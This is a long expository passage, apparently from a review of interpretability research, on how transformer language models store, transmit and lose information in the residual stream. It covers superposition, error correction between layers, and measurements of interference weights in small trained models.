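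In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model can recover from one vector. They kept the model's weights fixed, placed a single vector before a text, and adjusted that vector until the model reproduced the text. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, reproduced up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy.

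Because the model could have predicted part of each text without the vector, Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector removed an average of about 4,900 bits on passages from books. With sequences of random words, the model could reproduce only 792 tokens, but the vector still removed about 4,500 bits. The limit therefore seems to be on the amount of information rather than the length of the text. This limit is about 7% of the 65,536 bits that the vector's coordinates could hold in principle.

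How much information a vector supplies also depends on the model that reads it. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use vectors with 2,048 entries, but a single vector supplied about 790 bits to Pythia and 2,100 to Llama.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that 99% accuracy can be misleading. Kuratov and colleagues gave the model the correct preceding text at each step. When the model has to continue from its own output, one early error can make everything after it wrong, and the errors left at 99% accuracy tended to fall on the first two tokens. Tarasov and colleagues instead lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at every stage. Llama-3.1-8B still averaged 1,438 tokens, so the large capacity does not depend on a lenient test.

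They also measured how the number of tokens recovered from one vector changes with the depth of the model reading it. They kept only the first layers of Qwen3-8B, briefly retrained the shortened model, and repeated the test. It recovered 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight. The full 36-layer model recovered 774. This increase is what one would expect if several layers can together decode what a single layer cannot.

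### Why storage is different from use

A vector that reproduces 1,438 tokens does not show that components routinely send each other that much information. The experimenters optimized the vector over many steps, with access to every layer that would read it. A component inside the network writes its output in one pass, and that output has to share the stream with everything else. The whole network also decodes the optimized vector while producing hundreds of tokens, whereas a neuron computes one number from the stream at one position.

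Tarasov and colleagues tested whether a model can use such a vector for anything besides reproducing the text. They placed it before a question while leaving the original text in view, so the model had lost no information. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday scenes continue, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%; guessing gives 25%. In another test, they compressed all the text before the answer, and the model had to write the answer itself. Accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm.

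The researchers then blocked attention to the optimized vector at different layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag but progressively destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text. The vector therefore steers the early computations towards one output, which disrupts other uses of the same layers.

The optimization also did not find a code that works for every text. Runs that started from the same vector but used different step sizes produced equally good solutions that were nearly perpendicular to one another. In a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the researchers fitted one set of 256 directions to 50 texts and recovered an average of 742 tokens per text. When they reused those directions for 50 new texts, the average fell to about 9. Components that have to communicate on every text need directions that mean the same thing in each one.

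### Computing takes more room than storing

Most components also have to combine features into new ones. For example, a neuron might compute the logical AND of two features, responding only when the subject is plural and the sentence is in the present tense. Storing the results of many such combinations takes little room, but computing them takes much more.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) compares what a network needs to store its outputs with what it needs to compute them. The network receives features that are on or off and has to output d′ ANDs of chosen pairs in a specified order. For a fixed number of active features, a vector of width proportional to log d′ is enough to store the outputs. To compute them, the network's weights have to encode which AND belongs to which output. There are d′! possible orderings, so a design that can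 produce any of them needs on the order of d′ log d′ bits in its weights.

A network with a fixed number of layers has on the order of m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of ANDs the network can compute, d′, is at most on the order of m²/log m. For m = 4,096, ignoring constants, that is between one and two million ANDs. The number of directions the stream can store, however, grows exponentially with m. *Compressed Computation* (2025) calls this difference an exponential gap and gives it as a reason to expect strong pressure on models to compute with as few neurons as possible.

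Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that nearly reach the limit, with about √d′ log d′ neurons, for inputs with at most two active features. According to Shi and colleagues, allowing k active features multiplies the size of the construction by up to about k2ᵏ log d. At k = 10, k2ᵏ alone is about 10,000. Adler and Shavit did not prove that every network must grow this much, but in their construction, allowing more features to be active at once again requires a far greater increase in size than storing more features does.

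The limit applies to a design that must handle any task in the family, so a network built for one task can be smaller. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes the ANDs of all pairs of d features readable at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons that receive both features of a pair estimates their AND. Other active features make some of the same neurons fire, but averaging keeps the error small as long as few features are active. In the version where the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows roughly with √d, although there are about d²/2 outputs. The network can be this small because it always computes the same set of ANDs, and its weights don't have to specify an arbitrary order.

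These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. When trained to minimize squared error, the network handled only half of the inputs. When trained to minimize the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it handled all 100 by sharing neurons. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. However, this network's outputs were on average only about 81% as large as they should have been.

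## Whether errors build up from layer to layer

A single reading loses little when few features are active, but a deep model reads and writes many times. In a 40-layer model, each token's vector goes through 80 steps, one attention step and one MLP step per layer. If each step independently kept 90% of a message, only about 0.02% (0.9⁸⁰) would survive. Losses compound this way in a hierarchy where each level summarizes the report from the level below. They would also compound in a transformer if each step replaced the stream with its own output.

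Each step adds its output to the residual stream, so a message written at layer 3 is still one term of the sum at layer 40, where any component with suitable weights can read it directly. Later writes add cross-talk to that reading, but they don't shrink the message by a fixed fraction each time. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions, the message has length 1, and each of 80 later steps adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. Each addition typically shifts the reading up or down by 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Random shifts partly cancel, so after 80 steps the reading is typically off by 0.14. If every shift had the same sign, the total would be 1.25, which is larger than the message. The size of the error therefore depends on how later writes line up with the message.

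The same reasoning applies to a small change δ in the stream. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, describe each layer by its Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in the stream after the layer for any tiny change before it. The skip connection, the path that carries the old vector past the layer, contributes the identity matrix I. The layer's own computation contributes a second matrix, R. After two layers the change has become

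(I + R₂)(I + R₁)δ = δ + R₁δ + R₂δ + R₂R₁δ

The δ on the right is the original change, which has passed through both layers intact. The other terms are the layers' responses to it, which can reinforce the change, cancel it or leave it as it is.

Fernando and Guitchounts also checked whether neighbouring layers work as a pipeline, with each layer writing mainly where the next one is most sensitive. They compared the 64 directions in which a layer's output varies most with the 64 directions to which the next layer responds most. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is what random directions would give. In the middle layers of OLMo 3 7B, the layers' own computations overlapped more than chance, though never by more than 0.15. Both results fit a workspace shared by all layers better than they fit a pipeline.

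However, the skip connection protects only what a component has already written. A late layer often needs a result that the model computes in several steps, such as the choice between "is" and "are". An error in an early step affects everything computed from it, and carrying the original vectors forward does not correct those later results. Errors in stored messages and errors in chains of computation therefore need to be analyzed separately.

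### What wears down a stored message

Besides the cross-talk from later writes, two other processes weaken an early message. Researchers described both in 2023, in models that are small or old by current standards.

The residual stream's vector can grow longer from layer to layer, which weakens earlier messages. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured its length at each layer of several models. In GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, the length grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, making the vector nearly five times as long by the end. Components rescale the stream before reading it, so a message that stays the same size in the stream is about a fifth as strong when read at layer 41 as at layer 5. A component with weights five times as large would restore the message but would amplify everything else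 by the same factor.

Heimersheim and Turner suggest that this growth helps the model reduce the influence of old information. To delete an old vector, a component has to write its exact negative. The component receives only the rescaled stream, which makes the right length for that negative hard to compute. Making every new vector 4.5% larger than the last is simpler and gradually makes the old ones small by comparison. The weights seem to cause much of the growth. When the researchers fed random vectors of a fixed size into the MLPs of GPT2-XL, the outputs still grew with depth at the same rate between layers 30 and 43. But they did not fully explain the mechanism. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream also became shorter at some layers, which suggests that those models can cancel old content.

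Later components can almost completely cancel what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that some components free up space this way, and Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, using a model with four layers and 512 dimensions. They measured how much of each component's output remained in the stream by projecting the stream onto that output, so that 1 means all of it and 0 means none. For one first-layer attention head, this value stayed close to 1 through the first two layers, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention step. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 91% of the first-layer head's output.

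Janiak and colleagues checked that the six heads were responding to the first one by subtracting its output from the input the six heads copy from. The six heads then stopped writing the negative of that output, and 0.91 of the output remained instead of 0.12. The study covers one head in one small model, so it shows that erasure is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

Unlike cross-talk, growth and erasure are not accidental losses. The erased message was available to the whole second layer, and removing it reduced interference in later layers. However, an early message can be weak or gone by the time it reaches a component at the end of the model that would use it, because training adjusts the weights to what usually helps prediction.

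### Error correction in theory

Errors can grow as they pass through a chain of computations. If each step doubled the error it received, an error of 0.01 would grow to 0.64 in six steps, enough to confuse a feature that is off with one that is on. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note that stacking layers that compute with overlapping features could make the error grow exponentially. They therefore follow each computing layer with one that only reduces the error in the features.

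The cleaning works by rounding. Suppose a feature can only be 0 or 1, and interference has turned its value into x. Two ReLU neurons can compute

2·ReLU(x − ¼) − 2·ReLU(x − ¾)

which is exactly 0 for any x up to ¼ and exactly 1 for any x from ¾ upwards. A reading of 0.1 becomes 0 and a reading of 0.9 becomes 1, so the next layer starts afresh. Small errors disappear at each stage instead of accumulating, as they do in digital electronics.

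This scheme uses two neurons for each feature, so it would need far more neurons than a layer has. Hänni and colleagues prove that features can share neurons. For a stream of width m, one layer can reduce the interference on roughly m^1.5 on-or-off features at once, provided that the interference is already as small as about 1/√m. The layer reduces it enough to offset what the next computing layer adds, though it doesn't remove it completely. A network that alternates cleanup layers with computing layers can carry out a computation whose number of steps is any fixed power of the number of features. The paper's main text only sketches the proof of this last result.

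These networks have no attention heads or skip connections, so each layer receives only the output of the one before. They show that depth alone does not force errors to accumulate, even in a serial chain where that seemed inevitable. The conditions are strict, though. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs on which few features are active at every step, and the width has to grow with d^(2/3)k², where d is the number of features and k the number active at once. For k = 50, the factor k² is 2,500. The theorem describes how the width grows for very large networks, so we can't use it to tell whether 4,096 dimensions would be enough for a particular model.

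In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit point out that earlier work on computing ANDs with shared neurons was confined to a single layer because its errors accumulated. Their own layers produce exact outputs, so they can stack any number of them without errors building up. To get this exactness, they allow at most two active inputs.

Rounding also requires a gap between the permitted values. If a feature records how positive a film review is on a continuous scale, 0.6 may be the true value or a distorted 0.5, and the number alone isn't enough for a later layer to distinguish them. Even for on-or-off features, rounding only removes interference that stays below a threshold. If interference pushes a reading from 0 to 0.8, the layer outputs 1, which later layers can't distinguish from a real feature. A network that relied on rounding would therefore be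 very reliable in most cases but would occasionally pass on an error at full strength.

### Whether small disturbances die out

If trained models round off small errors, a small disturbance to the residual stream should have little effect on later layers, but the effect should rise sharply once the disturbance is large enough. Hänni and colleagues cite early observations of such "activation plateaus" in GPT-2 as weak evidence of error correction.

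A broader study, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), took the stream's vectors for two prompts after the first layer, moved gradually from one to the other, and recorded the model's output. The output barely changed at first, switched within a narrow range, then barely changed again. Untrained models did not have these stable regions, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and in larger models. There was usually only one boundary between two prompts, even though hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off along the path, so the stable regions are a property of the whole network and not of individual neurons.

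A plateau shows that the output is insensitive to small changes, which is a weaker property than error correction. To correct interference, a model has to suppress disturbances that are not features and still respond to those that are features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for this difference in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They took the vector at the last token of a short text after an early layer, rotated it by a small angle towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far the vector at the second-to-last layer moved as a result. The edge of the plateau was the angle at which this movement passed a set threshold.

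Their best candidates for features came from matched prompts. For example, they subtracted the average vector for sentences such as "She ran home" from the average for sentences such as "He ran home" to obtain a direction for gender. They then compared pushes along one such direction with pushes along a mixture of two. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of push that break the plateau along each direction alone. They modelled the edge for a mixture with parts a and b as

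(a/s₁)^p + (b/s₂)^p = 1

If p is 2, the network reacts only to the overall size of the push, once the two directions are put on the same scale. Such a response can't favour more directions than the stream has dimensions, so it could not protect features in superposition. If p is larger, a push has more effect when concentrated on one feature than when spread over two, as expected if the network treats a mixture partly as noise.

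For 318 pairs of contrast directions in Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30. Two other kinds of candidate feature had medians of 2.16 and 2.19, while random directions and other controls had values close to 2. The contrast directions also gave values above 2 in five other models. p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0 as the researchers gradually turned these directions towards random ones.

The difference is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs to be only about 5% larger than a push along one direction to break the plateau. If each feature had a fully independent threshold, it would need to be 41% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their directions only approximate the model's real features, which would lower p. In a small network that they knew was removing noise, the true feature directions gave p values between 3 and 3.4, and directions with a cosine of about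 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. The real effect could therefore be considerably stronger than measured.

The test still doesn't establish that the network removes interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect a general robustness that training produces, or a tendency to pull unusual vectors back towards the range seen with real text. In preliminary work, they also found that some directions with a high p don't otherwise behave like features. p measures how sensitive the model is to one kind of push compared with another, so it doesn't give the fraction of the natural cross-talk that disappears.

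Natural errors may also be harder to suppress than random ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment by Gurnee with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild a vector from a few learned feature directions. When Gurnee replaced an early vector with its imperfect reconstruction, the model's predictions changed more than when he replaced it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. Lee and Heimersheim later found that these reconstruction errors seemed less unusual when the comparisons were more realistic. Either way, a model's tolerance of random noise is a poor guide to its tolerance of interference, because interference comes from the model's own features.

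### A narrow path from input to output

Fernando and Guitchounts studied what happens to disturbances by multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers, which shows how a tiny change in the first layer's input affects the final vector. They summarized the result by its effective rank, a measure of how many directions share the total effect. The effective rank would be 4,096 if all 4,096 directions mattered equally and close to 1 if a single direction dominated.

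The effective rank was about 7 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 6 for Gemma 4 E4B, which has 2,560 dimensions and 42 layers. For OLMo 3 7B, it fell from 326 before training to about 42 after, so the narrowing comes from training, not from the architecture. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end, and that this limits how many independent features can travel from input to output.

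That conclusion is stronger than effective rank can support, because effective rank falls when a few directions grow, even if none of the others shrink. Suppose a network amplified one direction 100 times and passed the other 4,095 through unchanged. Its effective rank would be about 20, although a reader with the right weights could still recover every direction. Amplification does seem to be part of the reason effective rank is low in the trained models. Fernando and Guitchounts removed the part of each Jacobian that lets a layer amplify some inputs strongly even though its eigenvalues indicate shrinkage. The effective rank for Llama then rose from 7 to 45, and the combined effect of all the layers became smaller by several orders of magnitude.

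The calculation also treats each token separately, so attention can't carry information between positions, and it covers only changes small enough for each layer to respond linearly. Far more information gets through under less restricted conditions. Kuratov and colleagues recovered about 4,900 bits of text from one input vector in the same Llama model, while seven 16-bit numbers could hold only 112 bits.

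The narrowing shows that, by the end, the model has weakened almost everything in the early vector relative to a few favoured directions. This would suppress interference, but it would equally suppress a genuine message outside those directions. Losing such a message by the end may be harmless, because a middle layer may already have used it.

### Layers that cancel each other

The clearest sign that layers correct each other without any outside disturbance comes from Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They recorded what each layer adds to the stream on about 100,000 tokens and computed the cosine between the contributions of every pair of layers. Between neighbouring layers, the cosines averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 for some pairs, whereas they would be zero or positive if layers only built on each other's output. The pattern appeared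 in five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) and was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers.

If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, and some reinforced each other. A contribution therefore loses part of its strength at the next layer, but does not keep losing a fifth at each layer after that.

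Patrawala and colleagues then tested whether the later layer responds to the earlier one. They scaled the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input from zero to twice its normal size, and the later layer's opposition to it grew almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the later layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, particularly early in the model. This looks like compensation, but it may have another cause, because removing the contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

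The later layer also cancels some directions in the earlier layer's contribution and strengthens others, whereas a layer that merely weakened the whole contribution would treat them all alike. The researchers used the Jacobian of the later layer's own computation (R in the formula above) to examine the 50 directions that made up the largest part of the earlier contribution. For many of them, the layer's response was close to −1 times the change, which nearly cancels it. For another group, the response was about +0.5 times the change, which strengthens it by about half. Pairs of layers without this opposition mostly showed responses near zero.

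This is the behaviour one would want from a layer that removes false features and keeps true ones. The difference between MLPs and attention is also consistent with this, since most of the cancelling comes from the MLPs, which are the components that can filter out cross-talk. The MLPs oppose both the previous layer's MLP and the attention step just before them, while attention steps tend to reinforce one another.

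Patrawala and colleagues, however, favour a different explanation, in which a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer uses the context to cancel the wrong ones. In the number 1,808,202, a layer that processes the token "202" might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might then cancel those that do not fit. Numbers, dates and punctuation do receive more cancellation than ordinary words. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged about 12 cancellations across the layers, compared with fewer than 8 for the word "sustainability". Each additional 1,000 tokens of preceding text added roughly one more.

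More context gives a layer more information for rejecting a proposal, but it may also activate more features and so create more cross-talk to remove. The counts are consistent with both explanations, and the researchers did not test their hypothesis directly. To decide between the explanations, someone would have to check whether the cancelled directions represent plausible guesses about the text or unrelated features that happen to overlap with active ones.

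Models can work without this kind of correction, since GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack it. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, had appeared by 21%, and then spread to more layers. It also puzzled the researchers, because only the next layer has direct access to whatever it cancels, so the model uses part of its computation to write vectors that almost nothing else can use.

### Reserved subspaces

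A network can prevent interference, rather than correct it, by reserving a few dimensions for one kind of message. If no other component writes into those dimensions, later components can read the message without interference, however many layers lie in between. The message still becomes smaller relative to the stream as the stream grows.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found channels of this sort between attention heads in two language models. Heads in early layers write into low-dimensional subspaces, and specific heads in later layers read from them. The researchers split each head's matrices into separate directions, which let them predict from the weights alone which heads communicate, even when the heads are more than one layer apart. In GPT-2, a three-dimensional subspace carries an item's position in a list to later heads, so moving the vector through this subspace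 changes which item the model picks.

A stream with 2,048 dimensions has room for at most 682 such subspaces at right angles to one another, but it has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Reserving a subspace also requires that no other component write to it, so training has to shape the weights of all the other components as well as those of the two heads that use the channel. A network can therefore reserve space only for messages that it needs often or that tolerate little error.

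Messages inside a channel can still interfere with each other even when the channel has its own reserved space. If a model spread the positions in a list over the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, making the list four times as long would put neighbouring items about half as far apart, so a smaller error could confuse them. Merullo and colleagues saw this kind of failure in their Laundry List task, in which the model has to recall an item from a list. The model had trouble copying the right item when many items crowded the subspace, and its accuracy depended on their order in a way that otherwise seemed arbitrary. The researchers often raised accuracy by more than 20% by altering the vectors in the subspace or editing the weights connected with it. The prompt still contained everything the model needed to answer, so at least some of the errors came from how the model used the three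 dimensions.

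## How much interference trained language models show

The worked examples so far assumed how many features are active and how their directions overlap. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained model, so researchers have to estimate them and then sort the connections between them, called virtual weights. They try to separate the useful ones from interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful and exist only because the features share dimensions.

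The most detailed measurement is in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson listed every connection in a one-layer transformer and tested what the connections do.

### Every connection in a one-layer model

The model has a width of 256, four attention heads, an MLP with 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has about 2.9 million parameters and was trained on English text and code.

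The model's simplest connections run from the current token straight to the prediction. The model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the final residual stream with that token's output vector. The stream still contains the current token's vector, so the virtual weight from "IN" to "E" is the inner product of the vector for "IN" and the output vector for "E".

There are 16.8 million such pairs of tokens, but the tokens' vectors contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set the connection for each pair separately. Changing the vector for "IN" to strengthen its connection to "E" also changes its connection to every token whose output vector overlaps with that of "E".

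Other connections pass through the attention heads or the MLP. The MLP's neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced it with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input using 4,096 rarely active features. They then multiplied the matrices along every route between tokens, positions, features and output scores, which turned the 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

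They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions. Take a virtual weight w that leads from a source with strength s to the score of token j, and let pⱼ be the probability that the model gives to token j. The effectiveness is approximately

½w² × the average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) over the text

A large weight can have almost no effect, because pⱼ may be close to zero whenever the source is active. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

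A weight's helpfulness is the average amount by which the model's loss rises when the researchers remove the weight. The loss on a token is −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Removing the weight changes the loss at one position by

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw

where the final sw counts only if token j was the right answer. For a connection that raises the score of j, the logarithm is negative, because removing the connection takes probability away from j and gives it to the other tokens. If j is the wrong answer, removal therefore lowers the loss.

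### A connection that only does harm

The training text includes some academic paper titles in capital letters, with words such as ACETYLCHOLINE. The model can complete this word by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set. The term sw therefore never applies, and the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. Training would not have made the weight large if it could have set each connection separately, so the researchers attribute its size to the compression of the stream.

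The damage is small because other signals already make "utions" very unlikely. Suppose the connection adds 2 to the score of "utions" and the model still gives the token a probability of only 0.001. Removing the connection would lower the loss by about 0.0009 nats. If the connection instead added 2 to the score of "E", and "E" was the correct token and had a probability of 0.3, removing it would raise the loss by 1.7 nats. In the real model, the weight to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

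The same prediction shows how the model can get the right answer from imprecise messages. The researchers split the final scores by route. The direct route from the current token and its position scored "Mrs" highest, the attention heads scored "ely" highest, and the MLP scored "ATION" highest. The correct answer, "E", still had the highest total, because all three routes scored it fairly high and their wrong answers did not reinforce one another.

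### What the harmful connections cost

Random guessing among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats per token. The model's loss on text it had not seen in training was 3.38, so its weights together reduce the loss by 4.94 nats. When the researchers removed the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, the loss rose by only 0.01 nats, or about 0.2% of that reduction. Removing 85% raised the loss by a little under 0.1 nats. Performance was much worse when only 1% remained, which is roughly as many virtual weights as the original model has parameters.

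Most virtual weights therefore neither help nor harm the model much. The researchers estimated how helpful 1,111 weights were, using a sample in which the most and least effective ones were well represented. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, and those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and within each type of connection the strongest was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training puts strong pressure on the model to correct a harmful connection that often changes its predictions, but little pressure to correct one that rarely does.

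A separate random sample of 7,765 weights gives a rough idea of the balance between helpful and harmful weights. About 48% had a helpful effect on average, 13% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful, but the helpful effects added up to about 13 times the harmful ones.

That ratio is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much interference degrades a language model's performance, but it is imprecise. The researchers removed the weights one at a time, and the effect of removing many together may not equal the sum of the separate effects. Many of the individual effects were also too small to distinguish from zero, even with a billion tokens of text per estimate.

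The model is also much simpler than those in use. It has only one layer, so no later layer can cancel the interference, as neighbouring layers in larger models seem to do, or compute further results from it. It doesn't rescale the stream, whereas in most models rescaling makes each feature's effect depend on everything else in the vector. The model was still improving when training stopped. The transcoder does not reproduce the MLP exactly, and the researchers added the missing part back without scoring it. Some of the transcoder's features still respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too. The "utions" example avoids the problem of imperfect features because both ends of the connection are tokens.

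### Why size is a poor guide

Discarding a network's small weights removes interference cleanly only if the interference weights are smaller than the useful ones. In a 2025 note, Olah and colleagues examined whether this holds in toy networks, where the useful connections are known in advance. They compressed a network of 128 features into 16 dimensions, with each feature feeding a few others in its own group. After training, the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size. They had searched for settings that would produce this overlap because they had seen signs of it in an earlier language model, so the result shows that overlap can occur but not how common it is. They also asked readers to treat all their claims with low confidence.

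The Transformer Circuits Thread study found both helpful and harmful weights at every size in a language model. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were useful and led to the pieces the model uses to assemble Chinese characters. For another feature, which mostly responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights led to Arabic letters and were ineffective or harmful.

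Large weights can also cancel each other. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. Position information reaches the feature both directly and through the attention heads, and the two inputs offset each other so that their sum is nearly constant. Someone who looked only at the direct route would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position.

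A crowded network might also keep a useful connection weak, or never learn it, because strengthening it would disturb too many others. Removing existing weights one by one and measuring the effect on the loss can't reveal this. The note by Olah and colleagues also considers a different definition of interference, which compares the compressed network's weights with those of an ideal network that has enough room for every feature. The difference includes useful connections that the compressed network weakened or omitted, as well as harmful ones that it added. No such ideal network is available for a real language model.

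Evidence from larger models is indirect. In Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found many virtual weights that went unused across millions of tokens because the features at their two ends were never active together. They suggested that these were interference weights but had no further evidence at the time. These unused weights can't have distorted anything in the text the researchers checked, so the finding is of little help in estimating how much information the model loses. It is consistent with the idea that many overlaps are between features that are seldom active together, in which case the interference would appear mainly in unusual text.

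### Counting effective features

Another approach asks how crowded a layer is, without testing each connection. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features that a layer uses from how evenly its activity is spread among them. They start with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of the total activity over a large sample of inputs. The entropy of these shares is

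H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the number of effective features is F = e^H. If four features each account for a quarter of the activity, F is 4. If one of them accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Rare and weak features thus count for little.

Bereska and colleagues divide F, the number of effective features, by N, the number of neurons or dimensions in the layer. If the ratio is above 1, the layer has more effective features than dimensions, so some features have to overlap. They call this lossy compression because the layer holds more features than it could without interference.

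A ratio above 1 shows crowding but doesn't measure how much information is lost. The three features in a plane from the earlier example give a ratio of 1.5 if they are used equally, yet nothing is lost as long as only one is active at a time. The ratio describes activity over a whole sample of inputs, while cross-talk depends on how many features are active in the same vector.

In toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, the counts of effective features from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with the values that the researchers computed from the networks' weights. Small transformers used about 12 effective features to reverse short lists and 10 to sort them. When the researchers compressed these models to fewer dimensions than that, the ratio of effective features to dimensions stayed near 1 and the models eventually stopped working. Superposition probably failed because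 these tasks keep most features in use on every input.

The number of effective features also changed with training. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced it by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network then has to spread each feature over several neurons to preserve it, which leaves room for fewer features. In a network learning modular addition, the number fell sharply when the network stopped relying on memorized answers and began to solve new problems.

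They also tested whether superposition makes networks easy to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input. If it does, training a network to resist such changes should reduce its superposition. The number of effective features fell when the task was hard or the network small, but often rose when the task was easy and the network large. Networks with spare capacity may therefore become more robust by adding features.

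The only language model in the study was Pythia-70M, a small relative of pythia-1b with a width of 512. In one of its early MLPs, about 21,000 of the autoencoder's features became active at some point in the sample. The paper's text gives the number of effective features in that MLP as 5,600, about 11 times the width, but a figure caption gives 10,000, about 20 times the width. Later layers had fewer effective features, although the number rose again for a while before the end. MLP outputs had the most, followed by the residual stream and then attention outputs.

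Both figures are far above 1, so this MLP's output seems very crowded, but the count changes with the size and settings of the autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks measured in the same way, not as a literal number of features. Even if 5,600 were exact, the components that read this output could encounter little interference if only a few dozen features were active on each token.

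### Overlaps that recur in different models

In the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, chance partly decided which features overlapped. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found more regularity in language models. They studied Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, which different organizations trained on different data. They looked in each model for pairs of features that seem unrelated in meaning but have strongly overlapping directions, and found many of the same pairs in both. For example, features for places overlapped with features for data types in programming languages.

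Most of these shared overlaps have no obvious explanation. The researchers asked two language models to look for a link between the features in each of about 459,000 pairs, and at least one model found a plausible association in only 27.7% of them. In another test, a language model compared a strongly overlapping pair with a weakly overlapping one whose descriptions were just as dissimilar. It judged the strongly overlapping pair to be more closely related 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some overlaps may therefore reflect faint associations in the training text. For example, the researchers suggest that Beethoven and expressions of frustration might be linked because accounts of his life often mention his deafness.

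Overlaps from the two small models also helped predict how the output of larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters, would shift. This held clearly for some kinds of feature, such as place names, but not for others. Gong and colleagues concluded that superposition in large language models is "NOT random".

The two findings are compatible. In the simplest toy networks of Olah and colleagues, the features occurred independently, so nothing in the data favored one overlap over another. Features in real text are often correlated, and Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between correlated features can be helpful. Two models trained on similar text could therefore develop similar overlaps. If so, part of what looks like interference between unrelated features is information about which things tend to occur together.

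The evidence doesn't show that most overlaps follow such patterns. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, which form more than 500 million possible pairs, so some matches would occur by chance. A language model also wrote the feature descriptions, which may miss what two features have in common. Stable overlaps can still cause errors. Two models that share an overlap would tend to make the same error, so comparing their answers would not reveal it.

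### Whether the estimated features are the real ones

Both the count of effective features and the comparison between models depend on sparse autoencoders having found the right features. Their reconstructions are never perfect, for several possible reasons. The autoencoder estimates the strength of features with its own weighted sums, which cross-talk may distort. It may lack some of the model's features, or the model may store some information in curved or multi-dimensional shapes, which a list of single directions can only approximate. In the last two cases, the model's own components might read the information easily, so the reconstruction error is not a measure of interference inside the model.

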